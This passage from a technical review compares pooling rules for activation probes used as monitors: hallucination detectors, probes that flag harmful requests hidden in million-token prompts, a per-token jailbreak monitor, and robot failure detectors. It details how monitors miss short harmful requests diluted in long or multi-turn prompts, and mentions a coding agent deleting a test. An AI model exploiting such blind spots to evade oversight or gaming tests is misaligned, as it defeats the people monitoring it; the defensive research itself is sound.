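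3. For a false answer with pooled score $S^+$ and a correct one with pooled score $S^-$, training minimises $1 - S^+ + S^-$. An extra term penalises large jumps between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

As with the prostate detector, training lowers the scores of the worst false alarms in correct answers. Results were stable when Niu and colleagues varied $k$ from 0 to 20% of the tokens, where 0 means using only the maximum.

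The full version of HaMI also uses agreement among repeated samples. The language model answers the same question several times, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. HaMI then multiplies all the hidden states of the answer under test by $1 + P$, where $P$ is the share of samples in that answer's group. The states double when every sample agrees, and grow by only 20% when the answer is the only one of five samples in its group. The scorer can then learn to associate larger vectors with correct answers.

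Niu and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions with short answers. The best last-token probe had average AUCs across the four sets of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.84 for Mistral Nemo 12B and 0.77 for Llama 3.3 70B. HaMI without the agreement weights averaged 0.81, 0.85 and 0.81, and the weights raised these averages to 0.84, 0.87 and 0.83.

HaMI's advantage therefore comes more from asking the model again than from finding the right token. In four further comparisons, using the last token instead of the top $k$ lowered AUC by 0.7 to 3.0 points (hundredths of AUC), while dropping the weights lowered it by 2.0 to 4.3.

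Sampling several answers to a question and comparing them is slow. It took about 7.6 seconds per question for the 8B model, 8.6 for the 12B model and 46.1 for the 70B model. At the 70B model's rate, checking 10,000 answers takes 128 hours. For an agent, five extra samples would mean five extra runs. Comparing answers also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Keeping the maximum of each feature

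In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) looked for a detector that needs only one answer. They adopted a design from Yoon Kim's 2014 sentence classifier, which pools features rather than scores. For an answer with $T$ tokens and hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_T$, the design has three steps.

First, a shared layer turns every hidden state into 256 features:

$$u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h_i),$$

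where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature then keeps its highest value anywhere in the answer:

$$v_j = \max_i \, u_{ij}.$$

Finally, a linear head computes the score $z = \sum_j w_j v_j$, and a logistic function turns $z$ into a probability that the answer is false. Training requires only the answer's label.

This detector can take one feature's value from token 3 and another's from token 90, whereas HaMI selects a few tokens for the whole answer. The head can also give a feature a negative weight, so adding a harmless phrase can lower the score. The detector therefore doesn't enforce the standard assumption. It belongs to the same family as the feature-pooling model that failed Raff and Holt's first test.

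### Why averaging shrinks the gradient

Fujikawa and Sato also give a theoretical reason to prefer the maximum to the mean. Suppose a feature is active on only $s$ of an answer's $T$ tokens and exactly zero on the rest.

The derivative of $z$ with respect to the head's weight $w_j$ is the pooled feature $v_j$. With the maximum, $v_j$ is the feature's value on its strongest token. With the mean, it is the sum of $s$ values divided by $T$, so it is about $s/T$ as large. In the shared layer, the derivative with respect to the feature's weights $W_j$ is $w_j$ times the hidden state of the strongest token when using the maximum. With the mean, it is $w_j/T$ times the sum of $s$ hidden states, which is also about $s/T$ as large.

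Since every part of the gradient shrinks by about $s/T$, its squared length shrinks by the square of that:

$$\frac{\|\nabla z^{\max}\|^2}{\|\nabla z^{\text{mean}}\|^2} \;\ge\; c\left(\frac{T}{s}\right)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the largest number of informative tokens for any feature, and the constant $c$ depends on how much the informative tokens vary. If the informative tokens are all alike and every feature has the same number of them, the ratio is exactly $(T/s)^2$. With five informative tokens in 1,000, the ratio is then 40,000.

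The squared length matters because of what happens when training takes a small step of size $\eta$ on one answer alone. Let $m$ be the answer's margin, which is $z$ for a false answer and $-z$ for a correct one. The step raises the margin by about

$$\eta\,\frac{\|\nabla z\|^2}{1 + e^{m}} .$$

The gradient counts twice because it determines both how far the parameters move and how much the score changes as they move.

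Fujikawa and Sato limit this result to positive bags, meaning false answers, and to a comparison of the two rules at the same fixed parameters. They measure each answer after an update on that answer alone, so they don't claim that a model trained on many answers together learns faster with the maximum.

I would discount it further for practical training.

They trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels the effect of shrinking every gradient by the same factor. The assumption that harmless tokens leave a feature at exactly zero also removes the hardest part of the problem. In a real network, harmless tokens activate features too, so taking the maximum before training may well select the wrong token, and averaging mixes the signal with noise as well as shrinking it.

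The assumption is more realistic for sparse autoencoders, networks that convert activations into features that are mostly zero. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes each feature's maximum over an answer's tokens and gives its own theorem for the sparse case.

### Results on short answers

Fujikawa and Sato used five benchmarks and the same three models as Niu and colleagues, except that they used the base version of Llama 8B. Four benchmarks have short-answer questions, and the answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens. They trained most detectors on up to 4,000 answers per benchmark, one per question.

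| Average AUC, four short-answer benchmarks | Llama 8B | Mistral 12B | Llama 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaMI without agreement weights | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| HaMI with agreement weights | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Maximum of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

The maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but by only about 2 points on average. Averaging can't dilute the signal much in a 10-token answer. Even the mean of features beat unweighted HaMI in 11 of the 12 combinations, so on short answers, pooling features seems to matter more than selecting the most suspicious tokens.

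The number of features also matters. On one benchmark with Llama 8B, the maximum had an AUC of 0.833 with a single feature, which is the same as taking the highest token score. The AUC rose to 0.917 with 16 features and 0.924 with 256.

The shared layer has to come before the pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw hidden states first, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. A raw activation probably means little by itself, and taking the maximum of each activation separately across tokens destroys the patterns within a token.

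Once the hidden states were available, the maximum detector scored 2,564 to 5,273 answers per second, depending on the model. HaMI with agreement weights scored 0.09 to 0.28 answers per second. Both speeds exclude the time taken to generate the original answer.

### Results on long answers

The fifth benchmark, LongFact, consists of prompts for detailed factual answers. Fujikawa and Sato set limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens and changed the prompt to request answers of matching length. Average answer length rose from 188 to 391 tokens for Llama 8B, from 237 to 922 for Mistral and from 241 to 983 for Llama 70B.

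| AUC on LongFact | Llama 8B, 256 | Llama 8B, 1,024 | Mistral, 256 | Mistral, 1,024 | Llama 70B, 256 | Llama 70B, 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best last-token probe | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.720 |
| HaMI without weights | 0.683 | 0.818 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.783 |
| HaMI with weights | 0.675 | 0.815 | 0.673 | 0.714 | 0.722 | 0.784 |
| Mean of features | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
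| Maximum of features | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

The maximum's lead over the mean grows from 8.1 to 12.1 points on Mistral, as expected from dilution, and from 2.8 to 4.6 points on Llama 70B. On Llama 8B it stays at about 1 point, perhaps because about nine in ten of that model's answers are labelled false and many may contain several errors, so the evidence isn't sparse.

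The agreement weights no longer help for long answers, because two long answers to the same question will rarely mean exactly the same thing. Most answers probably end up in a group of their own and get similar weights.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the prompts and the share of false answers also differ between the two limits. At 1,024 tokens, the training sets contain only 69 false answers for Mistral and 35 for Llama 70B. The Llama 70B test set has 75 false answers, which by a standard formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between HaMI's 0.783 and the maximum's 0.788 is therefore too small to show that either is better. Mistral's 12-point gap is much harder to explain by chance.

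### What the labels measure

For the short answers, GPT-5 mini compared each response with a reference answer. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini judged those responses by relying on its training rather than a web search. Fujikawa and Sato found 95.3% agreement between the judge and human labels on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, but they point out that this doesn't establish the accuracy of the LongFact labels.

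Those labels may be unreliable. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, yet when the limit rose to 1,024 tokens, the share of test answers labelled false fell from 20% to 10% for Mistral and from 13% to 5% for Llama 70B. The new prompt may have led the models to make safer claims. Or the judge may overlook a small error in a long, mostly correct answer, in which case the label no longer means "contains at least one error".

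False answers are so rare here that even a few wrong labels matter. If GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged just 2% of Llama 70B's correct long answers, about 28 of the 75 "false" test answers would actually be correct. (On TruthfulQA, it wrongly flagged 8.5%.)

If such mistakes are random, they pull every detector's AUC towards 0.5 but don't change how the detectors rank. With 28 wrong labels in 75, a true AUC of 0.96 would be measured as about 0.79, and the true gaps between methods would be larger than the measured ones. Training can also tolerate random mistakes in principle. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) recounts a proof that optimising AUC on randomly corrupted labels has the same ideal solution as optimising it on clean ones. However, *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) notes that the noise can still hurt when data are limited, as they are here, with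 only 35 false answers.

Systematic mistakes are worse. If GPT-5 mini tends to flag names it doesn't recognise, a detector scores better by spotting obscure names. A detector might also use length as a shortcut, since *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports length-based hallucination patterns that recur across datasets. A feature's maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens, while its mean doesn't, so the maximum detector can pick up on length more easily. A baseline using only answer length would show how much of the maximum detector's lead comes from length.

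In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) consider a single label too coarse for long answers, which mix true and false claims. They had a language model with web search mark each name, date or citation as supported or not, and trained probes on those marks. The training loss covers every token at first and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each marked phrase, so training doesn't depend on an untrained probe picking out the right token.

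Even these labels are noisy. They matched a human annotator's labels on 84% of 50 phrases. In a test with planted errors, the labelling model found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. Answer-level labels derived from such flags would be even noisier. If the mistakes were independent, an answer with 30 correct items would have a 99% chance of at least one false flag.

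An AUC of 0.85 is also less useful for monitoring than it sounds. If the scores of false and correct answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the maximum's AUC of 0.849 on Mistral would mean catching about 19% of false answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. These answers are at most 1,024 tokens long, while an agent run can be a thousand times longer.

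## Finding harmful requests in million-token prompts

Google's Gemini models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories. A user can paste in that much code and add one short request for help with a cyberattack. If the request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, the witness rate is about 0.01%.

A second language model could check every prompt for harmful requests, but this might double the cost of serving each prompt. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model computes anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on short labelled prompts can find harmful requests in very long ones in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read activations from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

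### Short prompts for training, long ones for testing

The training set had only 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and 41 attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. The team left out long prompts because their activations are so large. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes.

The long test prompts were synthetic. To build each one, the team had Gemini recall public code repositories related to a short request, then filled the prompt with those that had permissive licences. The prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team placed harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, and ordinary coding requests before or after the code.

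An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but it also describes removing most of the long attacks because they overlapped with the training data. The published miss rates are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks. For example, a miss rate of 3.03% is seven prompts out of 231.

This construction isolates the effect of dilution well, because the evidence is compact and everything around it is harmless. It leaves out attacks that hide the harm in the code or scatter it over many files. The benign prompts are also fairly easy to classify, because they contain everyday coding requests and no legitimate security work on a large code base. On short prompts, the team's preferred probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, compared with 0.7% of ordinary requests.

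### Five pooling rules

The simplest probe in the study computes a linear score $s_j = w^\top x_j$ from each token's activations $x_j$ and averages the scores over all $n$ tokens.

The second is an exponential moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, introduced at Anthropic because harmful content drowns in the mean of a long input. Training stays the same as for the mean. At test time, the probe updates a running score

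$$E_j = \tfrac12 s_j + \tfrac12 E_{j-1}$$

and reports the highest value it reaches. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so this is close to taking the maximum score with a little smoothing.

The other three designs first pass each token through a small neural network, which gives a feature vector $y_j$. Attention pooling then uses several "heads", each with its own learned query $q_h$ and value vector $v_h$:

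$$\sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\, v_h^\top y_j}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}} .$$

Suppose one head gives 100 harmful tokens a value of 5 and all other tokens a value of −2, and the harmful tokens' query scores are 5 higher. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens get 94% of the weight and the head's output is 4.6. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they get 1.6% and the output is −1.9, close to the −2 it would be for ordinary code. The gap in query scores would have to grow from 5 to about 11.9 for the harmful tokens to keep 94% of the weight. The probe can fit short training prompts without learning such a large gap.

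One can see the same effect in the update that Kramár and colleagues derive for running attention token by token. Each head keeps its current average $A$ and the running sum of the exponentials, and a new token changes the average to

$$A_n = A_{n-1} + \beta_n\,(v_h^\top y_n - A_{n-1}), \qquad \beta_n = \frac{e^{q_h^\top y_n}}{\sum_{j\le n} e^{q_h^\top y_j}} .$$

With a running average, attention takes little compute because earlier tokens don't need to be revisited. But if the harmful request comes first, every later token moves the average a little further away from it.

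MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, replaces each head's weighted average with its highest value:

$$\sum_h \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j .$$

Harmless text can raise the MultiMax score but can't lower it. The highest benign value rises gradually as the prompt gets longer, and MultiMax sums that increase over all its heads.

The last design combines attention with rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the maximum over all windows. A harmful token therefore shares attention weight with nine neighbours instead of a million other tokens. In the example above, a window of ten harmful tokens gives 5 however long the prompt is.

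### Weighted errors and short-prompt thresholds

Every probe needs a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose the one that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the error rate on dataset $i$. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Ordinary traffic gets the largest weight because attacks are very rare. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds had to carry over from short prompts as well.

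The team trained each design from 100 random starting points ("seeds") and kept the run with the lowest validation error. They also published results from an earlier weighting, in which a missed attack counted as 1 instead of 5. The lower weight tends to produce fewer false alarms but more misses, so these results give a second point of comparison for most probes.

| Probe | Missed long attacks | False alarms, long benign prompts | Missed, earlier weighting | False alarms, earlier weighting |
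| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 4.76% | 4.19% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 92.21% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.90% | 3.33% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 0.87% | 23.40% |
| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 9.96% | 0.37% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax at test time | 1.73% | 1.85% | 4.76% | 0.49% |
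| Attention trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | – | – |

The mean and ordinary attention detect very few attacks in long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' results, ordinary attention missed 88% of the attacks and raised no false alarms on 812 long benign prompts, as expected from dilution. This contradicts their statement that attention's softmax weighting "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts".

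Pooling a linear probe's scores with a moving average instead of a mean at test time, and changing nothing else, cuts the miss rate from 99% to under 2% but raises the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 13.55%. The same change looked better on Anthropic's data. There, the mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier that used 2% as much, though not as well as one that used 9%.

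A probe with many false alarms may have poor scores or just a poor threshold, and the table can't show which. For the 20-head MultiMax, the threshold is probably a large part of the problem. Under the earlier weighting, its false alarms fall from 82% to 23% while its misses rise only to 0.87%. A developer could set a separate threshold for long prompts using only benign ones, without training on long activations. MultiMax might then come much closer to rolling attention.

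Some language models used as monitors also miss many attacks in long prompts. With a fixed detection prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of these attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13%, while the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%.

### What the overall scores hide

Kramár and colleagues rank the probes by their weighted error across all nine test datasets. Rolling attention gets 2.64%, ordinary attention 3.53% and MultiMax 5.35%. This measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic so heavily that a probe that misses almost nine in ten long attacks ranks above one that misses almost none.

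That order also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The error rates in the published table reproduce these totals with a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, ordinary attention would get about 7.3% and MultiMax about 7.0%, reversing their order. Rolling attention would still do much better than both, at 4.2%.

The version that switches to MultiMax at test time had a slightly lower test error (2.50%) than rolling attention, but the team preferred rolling attention because its results vary much less between seeds. To compare designs, they resampled their 100 seeds many times and picked the best seed in each sample by validation error. Rolling attention beat ordinary attention in more than 99.6% of comparisons. It beat the MultiMax version in 48%, so those two are effectively tied.

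These comparisons account for chance variation in training but not for the uncertainty from a small test set. With seven misses in 231 attacks, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 6%. The error bars for language models measure only the test-set uncertainty, so they don't mean the same thing as the error bars for probes.

The team also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. The search started from ordinary attention and arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long benign prompts. Kramár and colleagues describe it as trained only on short data, but they used some long prompts to score candidate designs, so it is weaker evidence that short data are enough.

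None of these designs reliably detects attacks spread over several turns. Detecting them requires combining evidence from different parts of the prompt. Rolling attention missed 26% of these attacks, its MultiMax version 22% and the AlphaEvolve design 32%. The 41 training examples of such attacks may have been too few, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which needed no training examples, still missed 13.5%.

### Training on long prompts

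Ordinary attention works on long prompts if it is trained on some. With that training, it missed 1.34% of attacks and flagged 1.17% of benign prompts, so the design can express the right weights. These rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the 231 attacks and 812 benign prompts, so the team may have tested it on a somewhat different set.

Training the probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit into the accelerators' memory and the team had to build a special system to load them in pieces. That is too expensive for a search over thousands of designs, but it may be acceptable for a single probe that will guard a widely used model, since training a probe on short prompts costs little.

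The value of training a probe on long prompts depends on how closely those prompts resemble real ones. If they are made by attaching requests to code from public repositories, the probe might learn to detect the join between the request and the code. A probe trained only on short prompts can't learn this shortcut, because its training prompts contain no such joins.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

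Even the better probes raise too many false alarms to be used alone. If one long prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of the rolling attention probe's alarms would be correct.

A cascade gives doubtful cases a second look. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds: the probe passes prompts below the lower one, flags prompts above the upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. The cost per prompt is roughly

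$$c_{\text{probe}} + f\, c_{\text{model}},$$

where $f$ is the share sent on. The first term is tiny, since running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model as the monitor.

To find the thresholds, they start by sending every validation prompt to the language model. They then return prompts to the probe from both ends of its ranking, classifying the lowest-scoring ones as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks. At each stage, they choose the end where saving a language model call adds the least error. Returning prompts sometimes reduces the error, because the probe is right on some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can have a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone.

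With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it sent 8% of prompts to Flash, according to the main text, or about 3%, according to an appendix. Most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The share of prompts sent to Flash may understate the cost, because rereading one million-token prompt costs at least as much as rereading a thousand prompts of 1,000 tokens. The saving would shrink if the first stage were uncertain more often about long prompts.

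The second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage misses because of dilution. If ordinary attention gives a long attack the same score as harmless code, that score falls outside the uncertain range and the prompt never reaches the language model. The first stage therefore needs a pooling rule that works on full-length prompts, even if it raises many false alarms.

McKenzie and colleagues instead treat the conversations with scores closest to the median as uncertain. They send these to the language model and average the two monitors' scores. This worked well on their test sets, where half of the conversations were high-stakes. In real traffic with one attack in 1,000 prompts, the median prompt is harmless, so this rule would send the language model ordinary prompts rather than uncertain ones.

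### A score for every token from one label

The Gemini probes judge a complete prompt before the model answers. Anthropic wanted a monitor that can also stop an answer while the model is writing it. This requires a score at every token, although each training label covers a whole exchange between user and model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, train such a monitor as follows:

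1. A linear probe scores each token from the activations of all the model's layers.
2. Averaging over the latest 16 tokens gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$, so one stray token can't trigger an alarm.
3. The usual cross-entropy loss $\ell$ compares each smoothed score with the exchange's label $y$.
4. A softmax over the smoothed scores decides how much each token's loss counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}} .$$

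When the temperature $\tau$ is very large, every token counts equally, as if the prompt's label had been copied to each one. When $\tau$ is close to 0, only the highest-scoring window counts, much as when training the prostate cancer detector. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1.

The softmax weights address a problem with copying an exchange's label to all its tokens, which trains the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on harmless text that opens both harmful and harmless exchanges. Suppose a harmful exchange has 1,000 harmless tokens with smoothed scores of −4 and 16 harmful ones with scores of 4. The harmless tokens, which are wrongly labelled harmful, would get 98% of the total weight if all tokens counted equally, but the softmax gives them only 2%. The probe can therefore keep scoring them as harmless without adding much to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring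 tokens get most of the weight, so training concentrates on the worst false alarms.

Very long exchanges could still be a problem. If 100,000 harmless tokens scored −4, they would again have about two thirds of the weight, unless training pushed their scores lower.

Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Two alternatives based on the highest score so far did worse. One trains on that maximum from the start, so the gradient passes through a single position, and the other shifts to it gradually. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much longer ones did worse.

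With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. The test used about 7,000 exchanges, each cut off at 20,000 tokens, in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the probe never raised an alarm. This rate isn't comparable with the Gemini probes' miss rate, which was measured on prompts 45 times as long and counted every harmful request. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than Anthropic's separate classifiers did.

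When the monitor is running, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because the average needs only one stored number. In the production version, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% of the weight on the probe's score and 45% on the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges and the combined system flagged 0.05%. The system used about one fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's earlier system, which ran one classifier on every exchange. Sending on only 5.5% would by itself cut compute by a factor of 18, and much of the remaining saving probably comes from a newer classifier that needs about a third as much compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the extra compute is about 1%, down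 from 23.7% for the first generation.

People paid to attack the newest system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They had found two in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier and five in 569,000 against a cascade without a probe. These counts are too small to show that the newest system is more robust, but they suggest that the large saving didn't make it much less robust.

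### When attention and the mean do well

Attention and the mean failed on million-token prompts but did well on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. This may be because those conversations had at most 4,000 tokens and the evidence was often spread out. On one medical dataset, the maximum and the maximum of rolling means nearly matched attention and the mean, perhaps because a few specific words decided those cases. Scoring only the last token gave consistently poor results.

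Even at these lengths, their attention probe's score for a harmful request could fall when the request followed a harmless one, such as planning a trip to Barcelona. In another example, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the attention weights were highest on innocuous words nearby, so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. With false alarms limited to 1%, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model.

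Kramár and colleagues also ran their designs on public datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and news topics, where training and test texts came from the same source. Ordinary attention had a median AUC of 0.983 and rolling attention 0.979. These results also suggest that rolling windows have an advantage only when text length changes between training and use. A developer whose longest prompts resemble the training prompts has little reason to replace ordinary attention.

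*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), a later study on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, also found no single best rule. It compared the last token, the mean and attention for detecting deception, high stakes and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. Dilution also occurred in very short texts. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were formatting markers that were the same in every example, so Bajwa and Poesio excluded them before pooling. A developer can easily do the same with any text that appears in every trajectory.

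## Detecting robot failures from task outcomes

Like Anthropic's monitor for model answers, a robot monitor has to raise its alarm before the trajectory ends, so that the robot can stop, back up or ask for help. The trajectory is one attempt at a task (an episode) by a robot that a vision-language-action model controls. The model takes camera images, a written instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs movements. The label records only whether the robot completed the task. A fragment is a time step or a short window of steps. The detector reads the model's action embedding, the internal activations from which the model computes its next movement.

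Failed episodes are common. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed on 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones. The detector also has to work on new tasks, where nobody has collected examples of failure.

### Copying the outcome to every time step

SAFE comes in two versions. In SAFE-LSTM, a small recurrent network reads the embeddings in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1 at every step, and the training loss compares each score with the episode's label. SAFE-MLP instead gives each step a value $p_t$ between 0 and 1 from that step's embedding alone, and adds the values up:

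$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} p_\tau .$$

Training minimises $\sum_t (t - s_t)$ for a failed episode and $\sum_t s_t$ for a successful one.

Both versions copy the label "failure" to steps before anything has gone wrong, such as the good grasp of a carrot that the robot later drops. In SAFE-MLP these early steps have the most weight in the loss, because $p_\tau$ is part of the score at step $\tau$ and every later step, so it enters the loss $T-\tau+1$ times in an episode of $T$ steps. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the start of the failure at 40% of the way through the episode on average for one model, OpenVLA. If a failure starts at that point, the wrongly labelled steps make up 40% of the episode but account for about 64% of its loss.

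Still, if every step after the onset counts as failure, the witness rate is around 60%, compared with 0.25% for the coding agent that deletes a test. SAFE-MLP's final score is the mean of the step values multiplied by the number of steps, and the mean works well when evidence is this widespread.

In simulation, SAFE-MLP had an average AUC of 0.78 on tasks not in its training data, and SAFE-LSTM had 0.77. The best other method, which checks whether an embedding is closer to embeddings from failed or successful training episodes, had 0.74. On a real robot arm with 13 varied tasks, SAFE-MLP's AUC was 0.87 on the training tasks but 0.64 on new ones.

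Episode length can reveal whether the robot failed in such tests. The LIBERO simulator stops an episode when the robot succeeds and otherwise runs it to a time limit, so a detector that only counts steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. For the AUC comparison, Gu and colleagues therefore cut all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one.

### The two losses of Hide-and-Seek

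Hide-and-Seek, the detector of Park and colleagues, also trains on episode labels alone but doesn't copy them. It averages the embeddings within windows of four to eight steps, and a recurrent network turns the sequence of windows into scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that a partly trained detector gives these scores to two episodes of five windows each:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
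| Failed episode | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Successful episode | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the failed episode, a mug starts to slip from the gripper in window 3 and falls in window 5. In the successful one, the robot hesitates over the mug in window 2 and then picks it up.

The first loss compares the highest scores of the two episodes. For a failed episode with scores $s_t^f$ and a successful one with scores $s_t^s$, it is

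$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} = \max\left(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^f + \max_t s_t^s\right).$$

With the margin $m_r = 1$ that Park and colleagues use, the loss in the example is $1 - 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7$. Training raises the score of the falling mug and lowers the score of the hesitation, but does not directly change the other eight scores. At this margin, the formula is the same as HaMI's loss for false answers with the maximum as the pooling rule.

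The second loss concerns only the failed episode. It takes the sharpest rise in the score as the likely onset of the failure,

$$t_{\text{on}} = \arg\max_t\,(s_t - s_{t-1}),$$

and requires the average score from then on to exceed the earlier average by a margin $m_o$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \max\left(0,\; m_o - \operatorname{mean}_{t \ge t_{\text{on}}} s_t + \operatorname{mean}_{t < t_{\text{on}}} s_t\right).$$

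The sharpest rise in the example is from 0.1 to 0.5, so the onset is window 3. The scores average 0.15 before window 3 and 0.5 from window 3 onward. With $m_o = 0.5$, the loss is $0.5 - 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.15$. Training raises the last three scores and lowers the first two.

The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}}$. Park and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 for OpenVLA, which makes the example's total 0.715, and to 0.005 for another model, $\pi_0$. The first 50 of 300 passes through the data use only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inter}}$, because the sharpest rise in the scores is uninformative while the scores are still arbitrary.

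Treating the highest-scoring window as the onset of the failure would be a mistake here, because training would then lower the scores of windows 3 and 4, even though the mug is already slipping in them. When Park and colleagues tried this with OpenVLA, balanced accuracy on new tasks fell from 0.834 to 0.803, and alarms came later.

However, neither loss forces the scores to rise at the right time. If every score in the successful episode is 0, failed scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 make both losses zero, and so do scores of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first pattern is the useless solution that Jia, Fang and colleagues found with mathematical arguments. So if Hide-and-Seek finds the real onset, it does so because the embeddings change there in a way that the network learns easily. That seems plausible for these robots, since Gu and colleagues observed that in most of OpenVLA's failures the robot freezes or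 shakes in one position, while another model's arm drifts into strange poses outside the camera's view. Subtler failures might not change the embeddings as clearly.

### A threshold that changes over time

Scores of successful episodes vary more in the middle of a task than at the start, so a constant threshold is too strict at some moments and too loose at others. Both detectors use functional conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for every time step from successful episodes held out of training. Park and colleagues calculate it as follows:

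1. Extend all calibration episodes to the same length by repeating their last scores, and put 30% of them in group A and 70% in group B.
2. In group A, compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a spread $\sigma_t$, the largest distance from the average at that step once the most extreme episodes are left out.
3. For each episode in group B, find its largest standardised excess, $D = \max_t (s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$.
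4. Choose $h$ so that a share $1-\alpha$ of these values lies below it. The threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + h\sigma_t$.

An episode crosses the threshold at some step exactly when its $D$ reaches $h$, so checking the whole curve requires only one number per episode. This is maximum pooling with a correction for time. If new successful episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes (roughly, they come from the same source in no particular order), a new $D$ is equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. With a small correction for finite samples, this keeps the trajectory false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$.

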